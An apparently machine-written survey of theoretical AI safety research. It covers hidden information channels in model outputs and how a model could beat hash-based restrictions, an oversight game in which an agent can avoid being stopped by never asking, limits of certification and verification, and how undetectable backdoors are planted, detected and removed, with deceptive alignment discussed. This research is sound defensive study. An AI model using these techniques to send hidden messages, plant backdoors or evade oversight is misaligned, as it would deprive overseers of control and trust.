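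Pfau and Irving consider a model whose average score on a known reward *R* is close to the best achievable. The model may also pursue a secret second reward, or use its choices to send hidden information. For example, if 1,024 programs are equally good, the choice of one can carry 10 bits. They expect that blocking the hidden information would also make a secret reward difficult to pursue. They limit the problem to settings where no single bad answer is catastrophic but harm can build up over many answers.

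A model that chose at random among equally good answers could do neither. Some training methods reward randomness directly, but finding the ideal random strategy is usually infeasible. A model that falls short of it can add randomness where it doesn't matter, such as in variable names.

In another idea, from theoretical computer science, the overseer picks a random hash function with a *k*-bit output and accepts only answers whose hash is all zeros, which should leave about one answer in 2^*k*. With a 10-bit hash, however, a model can keep its preferred program and try about 1,000 wordings of the comments until one fits. AISI concludes that a restriction has to apply to the important features of a solution and not to its text. A longer hash doesn't solve the problem. A program with hundreds of lines can offer thousands of bits of choice in its spacing, comments and names. Nobody knows an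 efficient way to find a good program that satisfies a hash of that length, so an honest model couldn't find one either.

Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer. If the rule doesn't label it evil, she wins.
3. If the rule does label it evil, Bob wins if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and that the rule doesn't label evil. Otherwise Alice wins.

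Suppose there are four acceptable programs. If Alice always chooses the one with a hidden flaw, Bob can learn to label that program evil and win every time. If she chooses each program equally often, his best rule labels all but one of them evil, and he wins three quarters of the time. If she favours some programs, he can win more than three quarters of the time by leaving only her rarest choice unlabelled. Bob can do this without knowing Alice's secret goal.

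With unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose uniformly among the acceptable answers. Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful answer has a harmless one near it with a similar score, so at least half of her answers are harmless. To make the game practical, they suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express. This limit would exclude arbitrary renamings of variables, but it works only if short prompts can describe everything that makes an answer harmful.

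A critic of the proposal pointed out that Bob could just as well label harmless answers evil. A model that would otherwise always behave well might then have to give harmful answers half the time. A defender expected harmless answers to be so much more common than harmful ones that random choice would rarely produce harm. The defender doubted that the game could keep the total risk low enough for high-stakes uses, but thought it could stop a model from planting flaws in many answers that all serve the same purpose.

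The critic preferred to penalise the model for departing from what a person would do next in the same situation. The defender replied that this could limit the model to human ability and would require a steady supply of human examples. Pfau and Irving leave open whether their game works when the players have limited computing power and data.

### How much communication agreement requires

All these methods need a reward that reflects what people want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much information people and AI systems must exchange to agree on such rewards.

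In this model there are *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every one of *D* possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about the state, separated by a distance *ν*, and exchange messages. They agree when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most *ε*, with probability above 1 − *δ*. The agents are honest, update their beliefs perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so Nayebi regards the results as a best case. The table gives the number of bits, up to constant factors, that they must exchange for some choice of objectives and initial beliefs.

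| Assumption about the exchange | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| None | *MN*² log(1/*ε*) |
| The agents' beliefs end up less than half as far apart as they began | *MN*²(*ν* + log(1/*ε*)) |
| Each bit shifts beliefs by a limited factor, and the agents first reach common starting beliefs by a set method | *MN*²(*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)) |

The last bound also requires certain conditions on what the agents know at the start. Nayebi proves that the agents can always reach agreement after a number of messages at most proportional to *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²). The first term comes from the messages needed to reach common starting beliefs, so the bound doesn't depend on *D* if the agents already share them.

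Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". The first bound supports this only if *M* is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and *ε* = 1%, the first bound is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes. People would have to answer a great many questions to supply that much information, but it's a tiny amount of data for a computer. With a million states and *ν* = 0.1, the last bound rises to about ten billion bits. These are worst-case figures, and people's actual values may overlap far more than the objectives in the proofs.

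Agents with limited computing power face a further difficulty, because they have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi proves that under one family of protocols, two agents whose beliefs differ by *ν* may need about 1/*ν* samples. If they disagree only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they may need about a million samples to notice. In the worst case, the number of samples grows exponentially with *D*.

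Nayebi infers from this that *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable". The theorem shows that agents can miss rare states, but not that a trained system will find and exploit them, because the theorem's model doesn't include such a system. Nayebi's more modest practical advice is to agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate checks on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

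### When to act and when to ask

One objective for such a short list is that an AI system should leave risky decisions to a person. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, add this choice to an existing AI agent without retraining it. At every step, the agent proposes an action and either *plays* (goes ahead) or *asks*, while the human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human may replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so the human can't stop an agent that chooses to play.

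The main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one state. If the switch doesn't make the agent worse off by its own measure, it doesn't make the human worse off either. This requires the game to be a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, there is a single function *Φ* of both players' strategies, and whenever one player changes strategy, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as *Φ*. The two players' expected rewards then have the form:

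- agent: *Φ* + a term that depends only on the human's strategy
- human: *Φ* + a term that depends only on the agent's strategy

When the agent switches from asking to playing, its own second term stays the same, so its gain equals the rise in *Φ*. The human gains the same amount plus any change in the human's second term. The theorem therefore also needs the *ask-burden assumption*, which says that the human's second term does not fall when the agent stops asking. If *Φ* rises by 3 and the human's term rises by 1, the agent gains 3 and the human gains 4. If the human instead valued being asked for its own sake and the term fell by 5, the agent would still gain 3 but the human would lose 2.

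The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. As Overman and Bayati acknowledge, the theorem is then straightforward, since anything that benefits one benefits the other. They treat the conditions as instructions for designing the reward, not as facts about existing AI systems. Their shared reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing. Someone must therefore specify which actions are unsafe in each state, which may be difficult if the agent is more capable than its overseer.

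With this reward, if any pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, one such pair does so with the least oversight. Neither player can reduce oversight further by changing strategy alone without risking an unsafe action. The guarantee weakens when the players' rewards differ. If each player's reward departs from a shared one by at most *κ* per step, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total reward by up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. For *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, the limit is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in one of the paper's experiments.

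In that experiment, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers added lava to it. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. After training, the two avoided the lava completely and still reached the goal. The agent asked the human for help on 28% of steps.

Overman and Bayati then trained two copies of a 30.5-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as e-mail or a smart lock. They kept another 30 scenarios for testing. In risky states, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. In safe states, the figures were 3.9% and 2.7%. The two models learned to coordinate without communicating, but the researchers had marked the risky states in advance and built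 the penalties into the reward. They leave tests with real people to future work. Their design is meant for agents that cooperate, since an agent determined to avoid oversight could never ask.

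## Certifying a whole system before it acts

An agent that decides when to ask for approval can decide not to ask, and its overseer may then learn of a dangerous action too late. A certificate issued before the agent runs would prevent this, but it would have to cover every input the agent might receive. The best-known argument that no general method can issue such certificates comes from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute, however long they run.

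### The argument from undecidability

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide for every program and every input whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program *H* could do this. Someone could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code, then runs forever if *H* answers "stops" and stops if *H* answers "runs forever". *H* would therefore be wrong about *D*.

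Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this result to dangerous AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They assume, for the sake of contradiction, that a test can decide for every program and input whether running the program on that input would harm people.

1. Take any program *T* and input *I*.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
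3. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. Applying the test to the new program would therefore solve the halting problem, so the test cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. That includes "never gives a harmful answer" but not "has fewer than 1,000 lines", which is a property of the program's text.

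Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no containment method can both stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. Their theorem doesn't rule out a method that blocks every program it can't verify as harmless. Such a method lets no harmful program through, although it also blocks some harmless ones.

Undecidability also doesn't mean that a particular program can't be analyzed. To illustrate the difficulty, Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 programs with only five internal states that seemed to run forever, though nobody had been able to prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, even though no single method works for programs of every size.

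Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that a designer can avoid having to certify arbitrary programs by starting from components with a proven property and combining them in ways that preserve it. In one of their designs, a "judge function" checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The model must always stop, because the judge function needs an output to check, so an agent that calls a model in a loop needs a limit on its steps. Such a system satisfies the judge function by construction, but Melo and colleagues call writing that function the main difficulty.

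A general-purpose programming language doesn't prevent proofs about individual programs. The seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, is written mostly in C and has a formal proof of correctness. This weakens one of the two reasons Alfonseca and colleagues gave for dismissing restricted classes of programs, which was that a superintelligence needs a general-purpose language. Their other reason was that it takes the state of the world as its input.

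### Finite systems that are too large to check

Real computers are finite, so an overseer could in principle try every possible input to a network. If the input has *L* bits, there are 2^*L* of them. But for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 pieces, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that sees only a model's outputs must, in the worst case, try a number of inputs proportional to the total. The only bad output might come from an input it hasn't tried.

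Reading the network's weights can help, but not in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study networks in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0. Such a network can represent a 3-SAT formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*.
- "*x* or *y* or *z*" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y* − *z*), which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is.
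- For "and", the network adds up the values of all the brackets.

For the earlier formula with three brackets, the network outputs 3 when *a* and *b* are true and *c* is false, but 2 when all three are false. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes max(0, ½ − *a*) + max(0, *a* − ½), and the same sum for *b* and *c*. Each sum equals ½ only if its letter is 0 or 1. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the network output 3 and all these sums equal ½.

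Deciding whether a network can give a specified bad output is therefore NP-hard, and proving that it never does is coNP-hard. Guy Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired them and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

The difficulty comes from the units that can be either active or stuck at 0. Once the active units are fixed, solving a linear program answers the question in polynomial time, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns. This difficulty is the worst case, and for many networks a verifier can quickly rule out most of the patterns.

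### Sound, complete and fast

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) turns these results into a trilemma. A certification method can have any two of the following properties, but not all three. It can be *sound* (it never certifies an unsafe system), *complete* (it certifies every safe one) or *tractable* (it runs in polynomial time).

| Properties | Method | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Search through all patterns of active units if necessary | May take exponential time |
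| Sound and tractable | Calculate limits on the network's output | Fails to certify some safe systems |
| Complete and tractable | Certify every system | Certifies unsafe systems too |

Calculated limits can be too loose to prove something true about a network. Suppose two units both equal the input *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network outputs 1 plus the first unit minus the second. The output is always 1. A method that tracks only the range of each unit gives an output between 0 and 2, so it can't certify that the output is at least 0.5. Splitting the range of *x* at 0.5 and checking each half separately does certify this, because the calculated minimum is 0.5 in both halves. But halving the range of each of 100 inputs produces 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

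Agarwal tried the method without such splitting on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified this for up to 49% of the region. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002.

For ordinary networks, the trilemma follows from NP-hardness if P and NP differ. Agarwal gives a second argument that is supposed to hold even if they are equal. In it, a system outputs 1 when its input exceeds a setting *θ*, and counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. Systems with *θ* = 0.04 and *θ* = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input there can't tell them apart. But a verifier that can read *θ* only has to compare it with 0.05, so the argument applies only to verifiers limited to seeing outputs. If P equalled NP, a verifier with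 access to the weights could settle Sälzer and Lange's problem in polynomial time.

### Stronger claims of impossibility

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that machine learning cannot produce AI that is both highly capable and safe. Yao defines a system as perfectly safe if no input leads to harm, and gives a weaker definition that allows a small share of harmful inputs. Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, using a reduction from logic formulas. Verifying the weaker kind of safety is also hard, but only if the allowed share is smaller than the smallest possible non-zero share of harmful inputs. With 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, that smallest share is one in 2¹⁰⁰.

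An overseer who can tolerate a higher failure rate can use random tests. If 300 random inputs all pass, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Yao wants at most one failure in a billion decisions, since even at that rate a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail every 11.6 days on average. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about three billion tests. Yao's more serious objection is that a low average failure rate offers little protection if a capable system searches for the rare inputs that cause harm.

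Another of Yao's theorems is about how rare safe systems are. There are 2^(2^*m*) yes-or-no functions of *m* bits, so if only one of them is safe, the probability that a randomly chosen function is safe is one in 65,536 for *m* = 4, and far less for larger *m*. But the function that tests whether a number is even is just as rare, and a beginner can program it. Rare functions are hard to find by random choice, but programmers and training algorithms search in a directed way. Most tasks also allow more than one harmless behaviour.

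Yao also claims that the safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume and that training will therefore almost never reach them. The proof sketch assumes that some tiny change to the weights always makes a safe network unsafe. This is true only at the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. If a network's outputs stay well below a danger threshold on every allowed input, they stay below it after any sufficiently small change, so the safe settings have positive volume. In Yao's sample of 50,000 random linear systems, 0.372% had a probability of harm below 1%.

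*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), a paper from the US standards institute NIST, applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to filters meant to block every prompt a policy forbids. The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Suppose there were a valid proof of this for some prompt and *n* = 1,000,000. A short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a prompt with such a proof, then print that prompt. Writing down *n* takes about 20 bits, so the program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the statement. So no such proof can exist, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

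The theorem does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any filter. The unprovable statement is about the length of a program, not about harm, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. The prompts the theorem concerns are, by definition, ones the policy already blocks. The theorem would also hold for a filter that blocks everything, and no harmful prompt could get past that filter.

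Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also considers systems that rewrite themselves. An alignment property here can be any set of behaviours that some programs show and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that certifying one fixed, finite system is decidable, though PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Certifying a property across all possible finite configurations is undecidable. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next change to itself will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

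Gumbau Mezquita infers that a system can have a lasting certificate only if it has stopped changing its behaviour. This doesn't hold if something limits the changes. Suppose an outer program that the AI system can't alter cuts every answer to 100 words. The system can rewrite the rest of itself indefinitely without ever giving a longer answer. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that such restrictions avoid the theorem but limit self-improvement somewhat, and that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

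Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI supervisors can't solve the problem, because a weak one would miss violations and a strong one would itself need certification. The theorem about weak supervisors covers only those that judge a system by its outputs on a limited set of inputs, not those that check a proof. Shamir's theorem shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE with the help of an untrusted prover, and the formal language the paper uses for finite systems describes exactly the problems in that class. But the prover may need exponential time.

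### Requiring a proof before a system runs

In Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), *Provably safe systems*, the burden of proof lies with the AI system:

1. People write a formal specification of what a piece of software must and must not do, with help from AI.
2. An AI system writes the software, together with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted program checks the proof.
4. Hardware refuses to run any software without a valid proof.

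George Necula proposed such *proof-carrying code* in 1998 for simpler properties of programs. The checker can be tiny. One for MetaMath, a formal system that covers mainstream mathematics, has 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People can inspect those lines even if nobody could follow the proof. Whatever the AI system's abilities and aims, it can't prove a false statement if the axioms are consistent and the checker and hardware work correctly.

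Undecidability is not an obstacle to this approach because it gives up completeness. A harmless program never runs if it has no proof or nobody finds one. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over most of the search for proofs, and cited a 2022 system from Meta that proved 82.6% of MetaMath theorems. That expectation has held up well. Fortnow reported that in October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof.

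David Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the term *guaranteed safe AI* in 2024 for approaches that combine a specification and a verifier with a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Suppose a tank must never hold more than 100 litres. According to the world model, a pump adds at most 2 litres a second. The control program reads the level every second and switches the pump off at 95 litres or more. A checker can therefore confirm a proof that the level never exceeds 97 litres. But if the real pump can deliver 6 litres a second, the level can rise above 100 litres even though the proof is valid.

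### How far verifiers have come

Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect most of the certified software to be ordinary code. AI would write this code from what networks have learned. An annual competition measures how much verification tools can prove about the networks themselves. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it calculates limits on a network's output and splits the problem into smaller cases when those limits are too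 loose to settle it.

In most of these problems, the task is to determine whether a limited change to an input can change a network's output in a forbidden way. The largest network described is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its problems involve changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. The contest's two vision transformers have only two and three layers and classify small images with about 60% accuracy. Their problems allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255.

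Verification can take a long time even for networks trained to make it easier. In 60,000 tasks on six such image classifiers, the verifier α,β-CROWN did not reach an answer within 1,000 seconds in 2,994 cases, or 5%. For one network the share was 14%. Another network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66.0% as both correct and robust to small changes.

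The verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and an early prototype did so 955 times. One set of test problems consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with known answers, so the construction behind the hardness proof now helps catch faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool that declares a network safe to output a proof that a separate checker could confirm. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic while real hardware rounds its results.

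For language models, the results are much more limited. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified one behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2. The proof covers a specially constructed version of the model and a fixed set of prompts, and the paper reports a counterexample outside that set. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that guarantees for large language models cover filters around the model, distributions of prompts or records of its actions, but not its worst-case behaviour. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of rare harmful outputs rather than prove that they never occur.

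### What someone still has to specify

Each of these proofs needs a formal statement of what counts as correct. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if people could write such a statement, they probably wouldn't need a neural network. That applies to complete descriptions of a task, but a safety requirement can be much simpler. In the ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, 45 small networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and engineers wrote ten properties for them without having to specify the best turn in every situation.

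Someone must also choose which inputs the certificate will cover. Agarwal considers it harder to ensure that these include every input the system will receive in use than to do the verification.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. The world model for this requirement is mainly a description of the computer, which its designers can supply. Tegmark and Omohundro also want DNA synthesis machines to refuse any order without a proof of safety. That would require a formal model of which DNA sequences can harm people. If the model missed a dangerous sequence, the machine could accept a valid proof for that sequence and produce it.

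## Hidden behaviour: detection, removal and filtering

A certificate covers only the requirements someone wrote down, and most AI systems have no certificate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to pick out suspicious filings for its auditors. The supplier has secretly built in a list of favoured people whose filings always pass. The model still has the 90% accuracy the supplier promised. A test on random filings would probably miss everyone on a short list, and even if it included one of them, the wrong approval would look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

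The authority may be unable to find the backdoor by reading the model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that, for some classes of model, no efficient method can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, assuming that certain lattice problems or the planted clique problem are hard. Aaronson reports that other researchers have since pointed out technical issues with the paper, and thinks the situation needs further work. The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. AISI notes that it needs a network with special algebraic structure and asks for a more general result. *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa's lecture slides from April 2026, limits it to "certain classification models" and mentions a newer result for a restricted class of deep networks.

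Even if nobody can find a backdoor in advance, an overseer may be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives, or make it harmless without recognising it.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines backdoor defence as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which all functions give yes-or-no answers and belong to a fixed class.

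1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, *f*\*, that differs from *f* on the trigger but on at most a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

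The defender can read the whole function and run it on any number of random inputs. The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − *δ* if some method wins against every attacker with at least that probability.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose each function in the class returns "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an *f* that returns "yes" on it and an *f*\* that returns "yes" on some other random input, which removes an existing backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would see a function with one random "yes" and an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it had.

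If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's *VC dimension*, a standard measure of flexibility in learning theory. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each function flags all tax filings with deductions above some limit, but may reverse its decision on one filing. Such functions can label three filings with different deductions in all eight ways, but no four filings in all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3.

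To test a filing, the defender draws random filings, labels them with the suspect function and trains a replacement on these labels. If the sample doesn't include the exceptional filing, the replacement will probably apply the general rule to it, and the suspect function's different answer then reveals the trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Each sample has about 1/(5*ε*) inputs, few enough that at least four samples in five contain no altered input.

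Christiano and colleagues prove that for VC dimension *d* the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*dε*))

where Θ hides a constant factor. With the constants in their proof sketch, a *d* of 1,000 and an *ε* of one in a million give the defender at least about a 98.5% chance of winning. When *ε* is close to 1/*d*, defence can fail completely, because an attacker can change the answer to one of *d* inputs whose labels reveal nothing about one another.

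### Defending and learning

The general method takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least when functions can consult a random oracle. For example, suppose each function looks up its answers in an enormous random table, except for one input whose answer is given separately in the function's description. Nobody can learn the table from a few examples, but a defender only has to read the description and check whether the given input is the special one. By contrast, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist.

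Christiano and colleagues also found that defence is much faster than learning for one natural class, decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, an input reaches a given answer after *k* questions with probability 1/2^*k*. In a tree with 1,000 answers, a random input therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions. Suppose the original tree needs *a* questions on the trigger and the backdoored tree needs *b*. Every input that gives the same replies as the trigger to all these questions gets different answers from the two trees, and such inputs make up at least 1/2^(*a*+*b*) of the total. If the trees may differ on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, then *a* + *b* is at least 40. The original tree almost certainly needs fewer than 20 questions on a random trigger, so the backdoored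 one needs more than 20, and the defender can detect the trigger just by counting the questions.

Christiano and colleagues call this check a *mechanistic* defence because it uses the way the tree reaches its answer. They have few other examples. The obvious mechanistic defence for logic formulas, looking for gates that receive unusual inputs, can fail. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate's inputs look ordinary, so the defender would first have to rewrite the formula. It remains open whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

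The connection with learning also helps against attackers who can only tamper with training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Such an attack works only if training teaches the model which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain a trigger detector with the same error rates. A trigger rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be planted this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could learn to detect every backdoor that was effective for the attacker.

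The defender needs representative examples of triggers, which might come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from an incident. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or control the randomness used in training.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves cooperatively when it detects signs that it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because the backdoor's trigger is random, and nothing forces a deceptive model to misbehave on a randomly chosen input. Training a replacement model may not remove the deception, because a similar training process produced it. They have more hope for a mechanistic defence that could detect how the model concludes that it is in training. The overseer of a real model may also have the model's full training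 history, which the defender in the game lacks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make a model's answers safe whether or not it has a backdoor. Or Zamir compares this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, explain the idea with a calculator that gets some sums wrong. To add 595 and 1,431, the user picks a random number *r*, has the calculator work out (595 + *r*) + (1,431 − *r*), and repeats this with other values of *r*. The most common result is almost certainly right, even if the calculator always gets 595 + 1,431 wrong.

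The same trick works for a model that is supposed to compute a linear function. Suppose the right answer for inputs *x* and *y* is 3*x* + 5*y*, with arithmetic modulo 101. The overseer knows that the function has this form but doesn't know the coefficients. At (10, 20) the right answer is 29, but a backdoor makes the model return 0.

1. The overseer draws a random pair, say (47, 83), and subtracts it from the query, which leaves (64, 38).
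2. The model answers 51 for the first pair and 79 for the second.
3. The overseer adds the answers and gets 130, which is 29 modulo 101.

Each of the two pairs, taken alone, is completely random. So if the model is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, whichever query the attacker chose. Repeating this 15 times and taking a majority vote brings the chance of a wrong result below one in a billion. This turns an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one with 30 questions, and the overseer doesn't need to look inside the model.

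The overseer can measure the model's average accuracy by testing it on random inputs with known answers, instead of taking it on trust. The only security assumption is that the correct answers are close to a linear function, which the supplier can't control.

Splitting the query fails with ordinary real numbers. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the query is 0.1, subtracting a random 0.7 leaves −0.6, which is outside the range where the model has been tested. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through the query, chosen so that each point alone is uniformly random over the permitted region. They extrapolate linearly from the model's answers at those two points to estimate the answer at the query, then take the median of the estimates from many such lines.

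However, the method amplifies small errors. In a region with many dimensions, most of the volume lies near the boundary, so the two points tend to be close together and far from the query. For a function of 100 numbers, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs to guarantee an error of at most 1 on every input. An attacker can still choose the answer within that margin. A refined version amplifies errors less and prevents attackers from pushing answers systematically up or down, but it needs some trusted data with harmless noise.

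The method extends to polynomials of degree *d*, where the overseer needs *d* + 1 points on each line. For *n* inputs, errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d*, ignoring constants, which is 160,000 when *d* = 2 and *n* = 100.

A different method covers *Fourier-heavy* functions of yes-or-no inputs. With each input written as 1 or −1, any function of the inputs is a weighted sum of their products. A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero weights is very small. An accurate model must then give noticeable weight to every product that the true function uses, or it would be wrong too often. A known algorithm finds these products by querying the model, and the overseer estimates their weights from trusted data, which gives a complete clean model. The method works for functions that depend on only a few inputs and for shallow decision trees. For some of these functions, cleaning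 a supplied model takes polynomial time, while theorists conjecture that learning from random examples alone takes longer than that.

For all these classes, the overseer is guaranteed to get essentially the same answers whichever accurate model the supplier delivers. Some answers may still be wrong, but the supplier can't choose which.

Language models fall outside these classes. To use the trick on a legal question, an overseer would have to turn it into several random-looking questions whose answers together give the answer to the original. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language allows this in any meaningful way.

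A more general method, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. If 84% of the noisy copies get the same answer, the smoothed answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than about one standard deviation of the noise. Smoothing stops backdoors that rely on tiny changes, but not backdoors that affect every input near a chosen one.

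Some practical methods lack such guarantees but work well on language models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits a model's weights directly. The method cut the average success rate of backdoor attacks from 99.5% to 1.7% on a Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% on a Qwen model, while reducing their capability by less than 1% on average. A good defence can therefore work against known kinds of backdoor, but a new kind might survive it.

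An overseer could also try to prevent backdoors by providing the random numbers for training and requiring a proof that the model's supplier followed the agreed procedure. Such a proof would be very slow for large models and wouldn't reveal malicious training data.

### When the outline of a model is readable

The negative results treat a model as one large computation that may be completely opaque. AISI proposes studying an intermediate case, which it calls "small circuits on top of heuristic functions". Future tools might show how the main parts of a model fit together but not what happens inside each part.

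For instance, a loan model might contain ten parts that each output yes or no, such as whether the applicant's income is stable, and a small circuit that combines these outputs into a decision. The overseer can check which of the 1,024 possible combinations lead to an unacceptable decision. The overseer would then have to find out whether any real application produces one of those combinations.

AISI asks whether the known results on the hardness of detecting backdoors would change in this setting. They might, because most encryption needs large circuits and may not fit in a small one. But one of the ten parts could still contain a backdoor. If the part that assesses income gives a false answer for one applicant, the small circuit will show no sign of the backdoor. The approach therefore depends on what an overseer can assume about the parts, for example that each is usually right and that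 they don't all fail on the same input.

AISI also asks whether, in some version of this setting, an overseer could use a model's own knowledge to construct the situations in which the model would misbehave. Developers could then include those situations in training.

### How much computing power a filter needs

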